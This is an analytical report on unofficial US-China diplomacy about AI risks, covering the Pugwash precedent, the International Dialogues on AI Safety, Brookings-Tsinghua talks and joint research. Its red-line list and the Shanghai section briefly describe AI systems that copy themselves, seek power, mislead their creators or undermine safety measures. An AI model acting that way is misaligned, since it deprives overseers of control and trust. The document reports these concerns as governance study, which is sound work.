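It is much harder to show that the Soviet scientists then changed their leaders' minds. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that they did, and Rani examined it step by step. Very little evidence survives of what scientists told leaders directly. Soviet officials began using the American argument, but perhaps only to show that they were willing to negotiate. They could also have learned it from American officials, who made it before and during the treaty talks.

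Soviet leaders had other reasons to accept a limit. They wanted an arms control agreement with Washington, and they may have decided that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks this explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's, that the scientists' concerns were crucial, but still calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. A reader fairly objected that these judgements are inconsistent. An even chance that the scientists swayed Soviet leaders is a good reason to fund such meetings, but it does not establish that they succeeded.

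Participants have claimed more for Pugwash. In 1972 Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences on Pugwash's first 15 years. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reproduce his list of six agreements he traced to Pugwash proposals, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. He was reporting on his own work, and outsiders cannot easily check such claims. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles for historians.

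Influence at Pugwash ran mostly from West to East, according to Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*. The article says some Soviet scientists could affect policy while the party leader favoured them, whereas Western scientists had less political power than mass movements. This account underrates Western advisers like Wiesner, but it explains why a few well-placed Soviet scientists mattered so much.

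An AI dialogue would match the Pugwash story if participants changed one another's minds, leaders listened to them, and their argument appeared in official texts. There would also have to be some reason to think that officials would not have reached the same position without them. For Pugwash, only the change in participants' minds is well documented.

### Oxford and Beijing: red lines

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an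 AI institute at Tsinghua. The research group FAR.AI organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, as it explains in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The forum became independent of FAR.AI in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

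The Oxford signatories called for coordinated action on safety research and governance to stop uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained and deployed a system. Zhang urged governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories, none of whom has a post at a company that trains frontier models.

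The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group, and the scientists drew up a list of red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and a report by Silicon UK, they wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
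- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to build on it. They also recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Two people from Chinese developers signed this time: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

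Some of these lines are vague. Any company that uses AI to write the code for its next model is letting AI help to improve AI, and the scientists did not specify how much human approval would be enough. Governments would also need a way to check whether a developer has complied, which a list of prohibitions does not provide.

### Venice and Shanghai: verification

The scientists took up that problem in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, at a meeting with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they argued that the loss of control over AI, or its misuse, could harm everyone wherever it began, and that states should therefore cooperate on safety even while they compete in other areas. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the institute's magazine, includes the recommendations in full.

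The Venice plan would require each developer to show its own country's authorities that its systems would not cross the red lines. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but for models above them the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the design makes harm unlikely, like those engineers prepare for other dangerous systems. The scientists did not think tests alone could provide this assurance, because tests give only a rough understanding of a model. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release.

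A new international body would bring the national authorities together. It would first get states to adopt a minimum set of measures, including tripwires (agreed warning signs) and a register of models. Later it could set common standards, which states could enforce by closing their markets to those who did not comply. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research. These funds would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

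Verification would let a government confirm a developer's test results without seeing the developer's secrets. The same methods might one day let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The scientists suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, and the Safe AI Forum later covered the subject in a research paper. Much of this technology did not yet exist in a form that rival states would trust. But the plan left most enforcement to each country's own authorities, an arrangement Washington and Beijing would find easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

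Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, both signed, as did two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories also included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a senior official from Singapore's technology regulator.

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum organised it with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. By then the scientists had experimental evidence to discuss, and they wrote that some existing systems had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. They combined the Beijing prohibitions and the Venice verification plan in a call for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.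 They also called for more research on systems that are safe by design.

The Shanghai statement had the same purpose as the previous year's red lines, although Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described it as the first global call to keep AI under human control. Bowman signed again, along with Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised xAI.

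### London: attacks by non-state actors

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance institute at Oxford University hosted it, and all four founders signed the statement, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The subject was now what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could do with AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") includes the statement in English and Chinese.

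The scientists expected that within a year, people with very limited means would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. Frontier models could already do in hours the coding work that takes expert teams weeks and find exploitable flaws in every major operating system and browser. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from affecting whole societies.

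They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set these levels in a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also asked developers to give trusted defenders early access so they could repair weaknesses, and to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models. They wanted governments to share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders.

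The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and limits on who could use AI's most dangerous biological abilities. For open-weight models, they recommended removing high-risk biological knowledge from the training data. This filtering is one of the few precautions that still work after a developer publishes the weights, though it would not be a lasting solution.

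The requests about open-weight models would mostly affect Chinese developers, yet the Chinese signatories accepted a text that singles out these releases as especially in need of testing and delay because they are irreversible. This is better evidence of a real concession than another general warning about AI, although the scientists who signed do not decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model.

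The two language versions differ in places. In English, the scientists ask states to recognise the common threat and "commit to prevention efforts", but in the official Chinese translation they ask states to commit to preventing it together. This difference is important because a state can protect itself without cooperating, though in both versions the scientists also give the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The closing figures differ too, which matters less and looks like a translator's mistake. The English has trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

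The London meeting had a narrower focus than the earlier ones. The scientists mentioned loss of control only as a later danger, and they asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models instead of proposing an international body to do it. They may have thought both governments would more readily cooperate against criminals and terrorists than let a rival verify their companies' work. If so, they gave up the most ambitious part of the Venice plan to make the governments more likely to listen.

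### Advisers to the two governments

Several Chinese signatories are close to their government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two staff members of the government-affiliated telecommunications academy also signed the Shanghai statement. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls CnAISDA's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. If that is right, some signatories now have an institution through which to pass on their views.

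Access does not show that anyone took the scientists' advice. The most direct claim of influence comes from Zhang, who said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policies and regulations. FAR.AI quotes him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), but he names no regulation there. As a founder of the series, he is in much the same position as Millionshchikov was in 1972. He may know more than outsiders do, but he also has an interest in the dialogues being seen as influential.

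Another Chinese scientist, Zheng Nanning, had more obvious access. He briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. That July he warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng is not on the published lists of signatories for the first four dialogues, so Chinese leaders had at least one source for this warning outside the group. Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials that July, so some of the scientists' arguments reached the government directly.

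The American side has much weaker government ties. None of the signatories of the first four statements is listed with a post in the American government. The closest is probably Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, when he signed in Venice. Bengio and Hinton, the best-known Western participants, work in Canada.

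American policy was also moving in another direction. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported that, in the week of the Shanghai dialogue, President Trump presented a low-regulation strategy intended to secure American dominance in AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty at an international meeting on AI governance in summer 2026. In the 1960s, the American scientists brought to Pugwash an idea that their government was coming to accept. The Western scientists at the AI dialogues have no comparable support in Washington, so an agreement would lack an American sponsor even if they convinced their Chinese colleagues.

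### Requests that reappear in official texts

Some of the scientists' requests resemble later government statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "forestall loss of control" and set up early warning and emergency response systems. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) repeats the idea that AI must always remain under human control and adds that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure.

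| Scientists' request | Similar official text | Weakness of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control (Shanghai, 2025) | Xi's speech and the conference statement, July 2026 | A Chinese diplomat had made the same point in July 2023 |
| Prepare for AI emergencies (Venice, 2024) | Xi's speech, July 2026 | The same diplomat had asked for warning and response mechanisms |
| Protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks (London, 2026) | Conference statement, July 2026 | The only evidence is that it came three months later |
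| Share warnings of misuse across borders (London, 2026) | US-China incident channel, September 2026 | American officials had raised misuse in Geneva in 2024 |
| Red lines that outsiders can verify (Shanghai, 2025) | None in the published US-China agreements of 2026 | No similar text to compare |

In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He also wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The dialogues therefore cannot have introduced the Chinese government to the problem of controlling AI. They may have helped keep the problem on the agenda or make discussion of it more technical, but the official texts are too general to show this. MIRI, an American research institute, collected many of these texts to show that China is willing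 to cooperate, so its selection favours that view.

The timing of the dialogues may be poor evidence that they influenced governments. The day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang opened that year's World AI Conference with a speech about balancing development against security risks, but his staff had probably prepared it before the scientists finished their text. The Oxford meeting came just before the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States and China both endorsed international cooperation on AI risks. Diplomats usually negotiate such declarations well in advance.

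The scientists have had the least success with the requests that would require the most from governments and companies. Their calls for an international body, checks on training runs and a third of research spending to go to safety remain proposals. Supporters of red lines have continued with a public campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose *Individual Signatories* page lists Tang Jie and other participants in the dialogues.

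### Too much agreement, too few developers

A common objection to the dialogues is that they bring together people who already agree. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and red lines. Many participants had also worked together elsewhere. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhang and Xue all co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

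Agreement among the participants can be useful. The arms controllers Adler describes shared a policy before their ideas reached Moscow, and a text with prominent Chinese and Western names makes it harder for officials in either country to dismiss AI safety as the other side's propaganda. But at Pugwash the Americans won over Soviet scientists who had doubted them, which is the best-documented part of the story. Nobody has documented a similar change of mind at the AI dialogues. The people the scientists most need to persuade include American officials whose priority is staying ahead of China, and executives in both countries who expect to lose customers if they delay a model.

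Few of those executives or their staff have signed. Bowman is the only person listed for the first four dialogues who has a post at a leading American developer. The listed staff of Chinese developers are from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun. Nobody is listed from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Some company leaders met the scientists after the drafting in Beijing and Shanghai, but they heard finished proposals and did not help write them.

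Gardels's essay for the Venice hosts comes closest to a reply from the organisers. He argues that investment and national rivalry have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this. The Safe AI Forum accepts no funding from AI companies, which supports its claim to independence. Gardels's argument is reasonable for a group that wants to warn the public and governments, but less convincing for requests about safety cases or data filtering, which only developers can carry out and which they understand best.

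## Unofficial policy talks with AI companies in the room

The scientists in the International Dialogues publish what they agree on. Most other unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese experts are quieter and are meant to give officials ideas rather than win over the public. The participants are mainly former officials, retired officers and policy researchers. AI companies have sent staff to a few of these talks, most notably in Geneva in 2023, where no Chinese company took part.

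### How conveners run a meeting

Two institutions, one from each country, usually convene a Track II dialogue, and each chooses its own delegation. A mediation group from a third country can also bring the two sides together. Foundations often fund the talks, which helps participants show they are not working for a government. For example, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

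Those two teams met in neutral countries. In an August 2026 article for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian, who takes part in the talks for Tsinghua, wrote that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. She considers online platforms and meetings in third countries essential.

Many conveners use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Some also control when the press can report a meeting. In May 2024, American participants in a separate series gave interviews before a meeting in Thailand on condition that the story appear only after the talks ended, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Governments also benefit from discretion. David Edelman of MIT, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, said in Brookings' *From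 Geneva* (2026) that participants explore ideas rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results.

Conveners look for people who know the subject and can get officials to listen. Retired officials can often do both. The Americans in Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. His team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. A former senior official on the team also described briefing old colleagues "over a beer", and could only hope that the Chinese participants did something similar.

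The Thailand series used invented incidents to move the discussion beyond general principles. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" killed a pilot from the other country because its algorithm made a mistake. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had done extensive safety work beforehand and been open about it. According to the former official, this persuaded the Chinese participants that they had to discuss details. The group then worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents.

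### The Brookings-Tsinghua series

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue in October 2019, former under secretary of defense Colin Kahl said in a Brookings transcript (2025). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The series therefore continued through the pandemic and the two-year gap in official talks on AI.

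The dialogue has focused mainly on AI in weapons and military decisions. By April 2024 the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that people should oversee such weapons and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Most governments could accept these broad principles without changing much.

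The glossary was more practical. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, to show where the meanings differed, rather than trying to negotiate common ones. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls the result, which came out in August 2024, "parallel glossaries", which is more accurate than China Daily's description of it as a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, said the point was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

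Shanahan's experience suggests this was worth the effort. In the Thailand series, the Americans and Chinese misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. Even a simple word could cause confusion in translation, as when the Americans' "system" might come back from Chinese as "platform".

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have since turned to dangers outside the armed forces. Members of both delegations wrote the essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a subject that the American government also made central to the official dialogue in 2026. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, described progress over the seven years as jagged, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that brought sudden progress. This unevenness is a reason for patience, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a slow dialogue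 has failed.

### Company staff in Geneva

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known mainly for its work in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The White House knew about them, as did British and Chinese officials.

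The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals. Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing. No Chinese AI company attended, so if the two sides had agreed on a precaution, only the Western companies could have adopted it straight away. Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic could describe how their company tested its models and take suggestions back to the people who trained them. A Tsinghua professor could explain how Chinese officials saw the problem but could not change how ByteDance or Baidu tested their models.

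Xiao's article suggests that companies may stay away partly because they fear political, regulatory or reputational trouble. She wants experts to be able to compare methods and disagree openly without exposing their employers to it. Chinese companies have good reason to worry after the American accusations of distillation, and an American company that shares technical advice with Chinese competitors may have to explain itself to Congress.

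Companies also bring more sensitive knowledge to the talks. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American research institute IAPS, warns that participants may spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive or dual-use abilities, or reveal more than they intended about what existing systems can do. Unlike a retired diplomat, who knows little that would help a rival train a model, an engineer might give something away while answering an ordinary question. An earlier IAPS guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), collected good practice from comparable events and ways to avoid harm.

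Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks some exchange on testing is still possible. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he acknowledged the danger of helping a rival but favoured sharing fairly general information about how to test for serious risks. In his view, Chinese developers do much less of this testing than American ones, partly because they already spend so much effort complying with Chinese regulation. If he is right, Chinese companies could gain the most from such a meeting, and Americans would also benefit if Chinese models became safer.

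Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese developers, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in several of these talks. These experts would probably reject any test that required access to a model's weights or code. American companies also limit what they share. In 2026, Anthropic refused a Chinese request for access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

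### Twelve dialogues, few companies

Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to a September 2026 article in the ChinaTalk newsletter by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) cites an earlier Concordia count of eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues between 2022 and spring 2024. Only two of the eight focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI.

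Twelve dialogues may involve fewer than twelve separate groups of people. Tsinghua CISS, for example, also held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026). If one centre hosts several dialogues, losing that centre or its official support would damage more than one.

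Kimmel gives the total without a list, so it does not show how many of the twelve include companies. The better-known cases differ in who is missing:

| Dialogue | Western developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meetings, 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, signatories of the first four statements | One employee of Anthropic | Staff of Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun |
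| Brookings-Tsinghua series | Delegation of national security and technology experts | Delegation of national security and technology experts |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI do not appear in the first two rows. But Geopolitechs mentions contacts among companies as well as think tanks during the gap in official talks, so some Chinese developers may take part in unpublicised meetings.

Camp and Bachman found that most participants in existing dialogues had a background in foreign policy or the armed forces, and too few came from industry or technical research. They recommended inviting more technical experts and giving the American national laboratories a leading role as organisers. Both work at Sandia, which would be one of those organisers and took part in the nuclear exchange with China in the 1990s. That experience is relevant, but it would not solve the shortage of people who train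 frontier models.

### What the two sides could discuss

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 US and Chinese documents on AI policy and corporate governance, examined in their original languages. It sorted their contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and compared which risks each country's documents mentioned and which ways of governing AI they favoured. It found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the need to involve many kinds of organisation in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

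This is a sensible way to draw up an agenda, since neither side has to start from the other's proposal. But it measures what governments and companies are willing to put in writing rather than what they care about most, and they can use similar words and still disagree. Kimmel points to Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". A government could use that phrase to mean protecting users or keeping out foreign technology.

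Geopolitechs reports such a difference in the meetings. Chinese participants tend to raise existing problems, such as chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and registering models with regulators, while Americans talk more about future systems that might deceive their operators or escape control. Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead a discussion of AI safety. The Americans reply that state laws and older federal rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity already apply. They have also suggested practical subjects for cooperation, including tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, assessments of biological risk, and limits on what AI agents may do without permission.

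Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for an official US-China dialogue, some of them taken from Siddiqui and colleagues. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Everyone scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

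Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials put the feasibility of only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, misuse by non-state actors, controls on models' biological abilities, and AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

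The two topics that the officials favoured, nuclear risk and open-source software, have advantages. The two governments had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk under Biden and could build on it. Both countries depend on open-source software, so a fix made in one also protects the other. They could begin the software work with a statement of principles, though Kimmel notes that the work would require close cooperation.

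Kimmel's article describes the failures that people in the officials' position remember, though it does not give each official's reasons for doubting the other ten. China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese armed forces did not connect the American defence secretary's call on an emergency line. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online to help their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. A political crisis could likewise suspend an AI agreement, officials could leave a hotline unanswered, or the two sides could disagree about whether an attack was deliberate.

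The survey is too small to show what former American officials think in general. Kimmel recruited the seven officials through personal contacts, and the other six through contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, a two-point change in one person's score moves the average by almost 0.3, so whether a topic scored just above or just below the middle of the scale may have depended on who answered. The percentages also need careful reading, because a score above the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is not quite a forecast that progress is more likely than not.

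The gap between the groups is more informative because it appeared on nearly every topic. It fits the groups' experience, since the officials had watched talks fail, and people who expected nothing from Track II would probably not spend their time on it. The survey cannot show which group is right. Kimmel also asked about official talks, so laboratories or researchers might still make progress by themselves on a subject that scored low. And the survey had no separate group of Chinese officials, whose view of what is feasible matters just as much.

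### The nuclear statement of 2024

Supporters of Track II often point to Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Brookings lists agreement on this principle among the contributions of its dialogue with Tsinghua. The timing is consistent with that claim, since the two teams had publicly reported their common position by April 2024.

However, the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in a joint document in 2022, as Camp and Bachman note, so the principle did not originate with the two teams. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. Official talks took place in Geneva later that month, and Concordia AI's newsletter credits them with the eventual agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI risks with Xi in August.

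Participants also disagree about how AI reached the presidents' agenda. One of the Americans in Thailand thought AI would probably not have been part of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit without Track II, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council, remembers persistent pressure from the Biden administration. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" and later saw little disadvantage in agreeing. Each credits the channel they worked in, and both could have helped.

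Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* makes a stronger claim, that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva. But Hass called that meeting "shambolic" and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Nearly five years of unofficial talks may have made officials more willing to meet, but they evidently did not prepare the delegations to negotiate.

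Since Washington had settled its position by 2022, the unofficial talks could have made a difference mainly in Beijing. Tsinghua's experts could explore the commitment without binding their government and then report that it was acceptable. This account of how Track II helped is plausible, but confirming it would require testimony or documents from the Chinese side. The 2024 statement is therefore weak evidence that unofficial talks can produce an agreement, but somewhat better evidence that they can identify one both governments might accept.

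### Official limits and the risk of empty talk

Critics say that Chinese participants can't speak freely, so Americans hear a polite version of government policy. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, partly supports this view. He said in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it gives the Chinese side a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that signal, a Chinese expert or company has good reason to be careful. The former senior official in the Thailand series also assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans.

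That official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their arguments to reach Beijing and an intelligence report might get them there faster. This reasoning has some merit, provided that the Americans bring only what they are happy for the Chinese government to read. Close ties to the state can also make a participant more useful, as they did for the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. If a well-connected Chinese expert suddenly becomes willing to discuss a subject, this may be an early sign that officials are willing too. Geopolitechs found the discussions serious and sometimes intense, with participants on both sides willing to admit what they could learn from the other country.

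State limits restrict what Chinese company staff can contribute. A developer's engineers are useful because they know things that officials do not, but the Chinese government may be least willing to let them discuss those things. American participants can usually say what they like, but the next administration may ignore them, as the second Trump administration did for more than a year when its senior officials dismissed AI safety. Many Chinese observers doubt that any American promise would survive a change of government.

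The other complaint is that talks become a way of stalling. Kimmel attributes it to a group of American policymakers who think China gains from delay, and accepts that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Kimmel suggests choosing subjects where both countries lose if they don't cooperate, and leaving disputes such as export controls to economic negotiators. Edelman defends the talks more modestly, arguing that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so outsiders can develop options that a government may later take up or ignore.

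Neither reply guarantees that anyone will use the ideas. Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua have produced glossaries, essays and common principles. That is reasonable output for a small foundation-funded project, but it has not visibly changed how any developer tests a model. Company staff could help put ideas from the talks into practice sooner. For that to happen in both countries, Chinese developers would have to attend and send people with enough authority to get a better test adopted at their companies.

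## Joint research and shared scientific reports

Much of the contact between American and Chinese AI specialists happens outside organised dialogues. They write papers together, contribute to international reports on AI risks, and have begun to study how each country could check the other's claims. A joint paper needs little more than two willing authors, but verification research comes closer to information that companies and governments want to protect, so the partners have to think harder about what each side learns.

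### Joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). In AI safety, China has been the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Even so, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

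These figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they describe the field before chatbots made AI safety a political subject and before the accusations of distillation. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national shares overlap.

The pool of possible Chinese partners has grown. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, where staff can usually publish with foreigners more easily than company employees can. But the count does not show how many papers had an American author.

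Companies have also done cross-border research. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical for developers everywhere to train much deeper neural networks. The institute's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. Americans could cite this example either in favour of open research or as a reason to fear it.

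### Shared assessments of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the first full edition, in 2025.

Xu (2026) reports in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* that more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with nominations or support from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The American government withheld its support, although American researchers helped to write the report, so official backing was stronger from China than from the United States.

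Countries nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says and do not have to negotiate each sentence with governments. The report makes no policy recommendations. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, said the original aim was a "shared evidence base" for officials who could not agree on the technical facts. A government can support such a project without taking on any obligations, which helps explain why so many do.

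The 2026 edition does warn, however, that developers cannot recall open-weight models, that users can remove the models' safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace. Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models. Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss the warning as purely American, although China's support for the report does not mean that its government endorses the warning.

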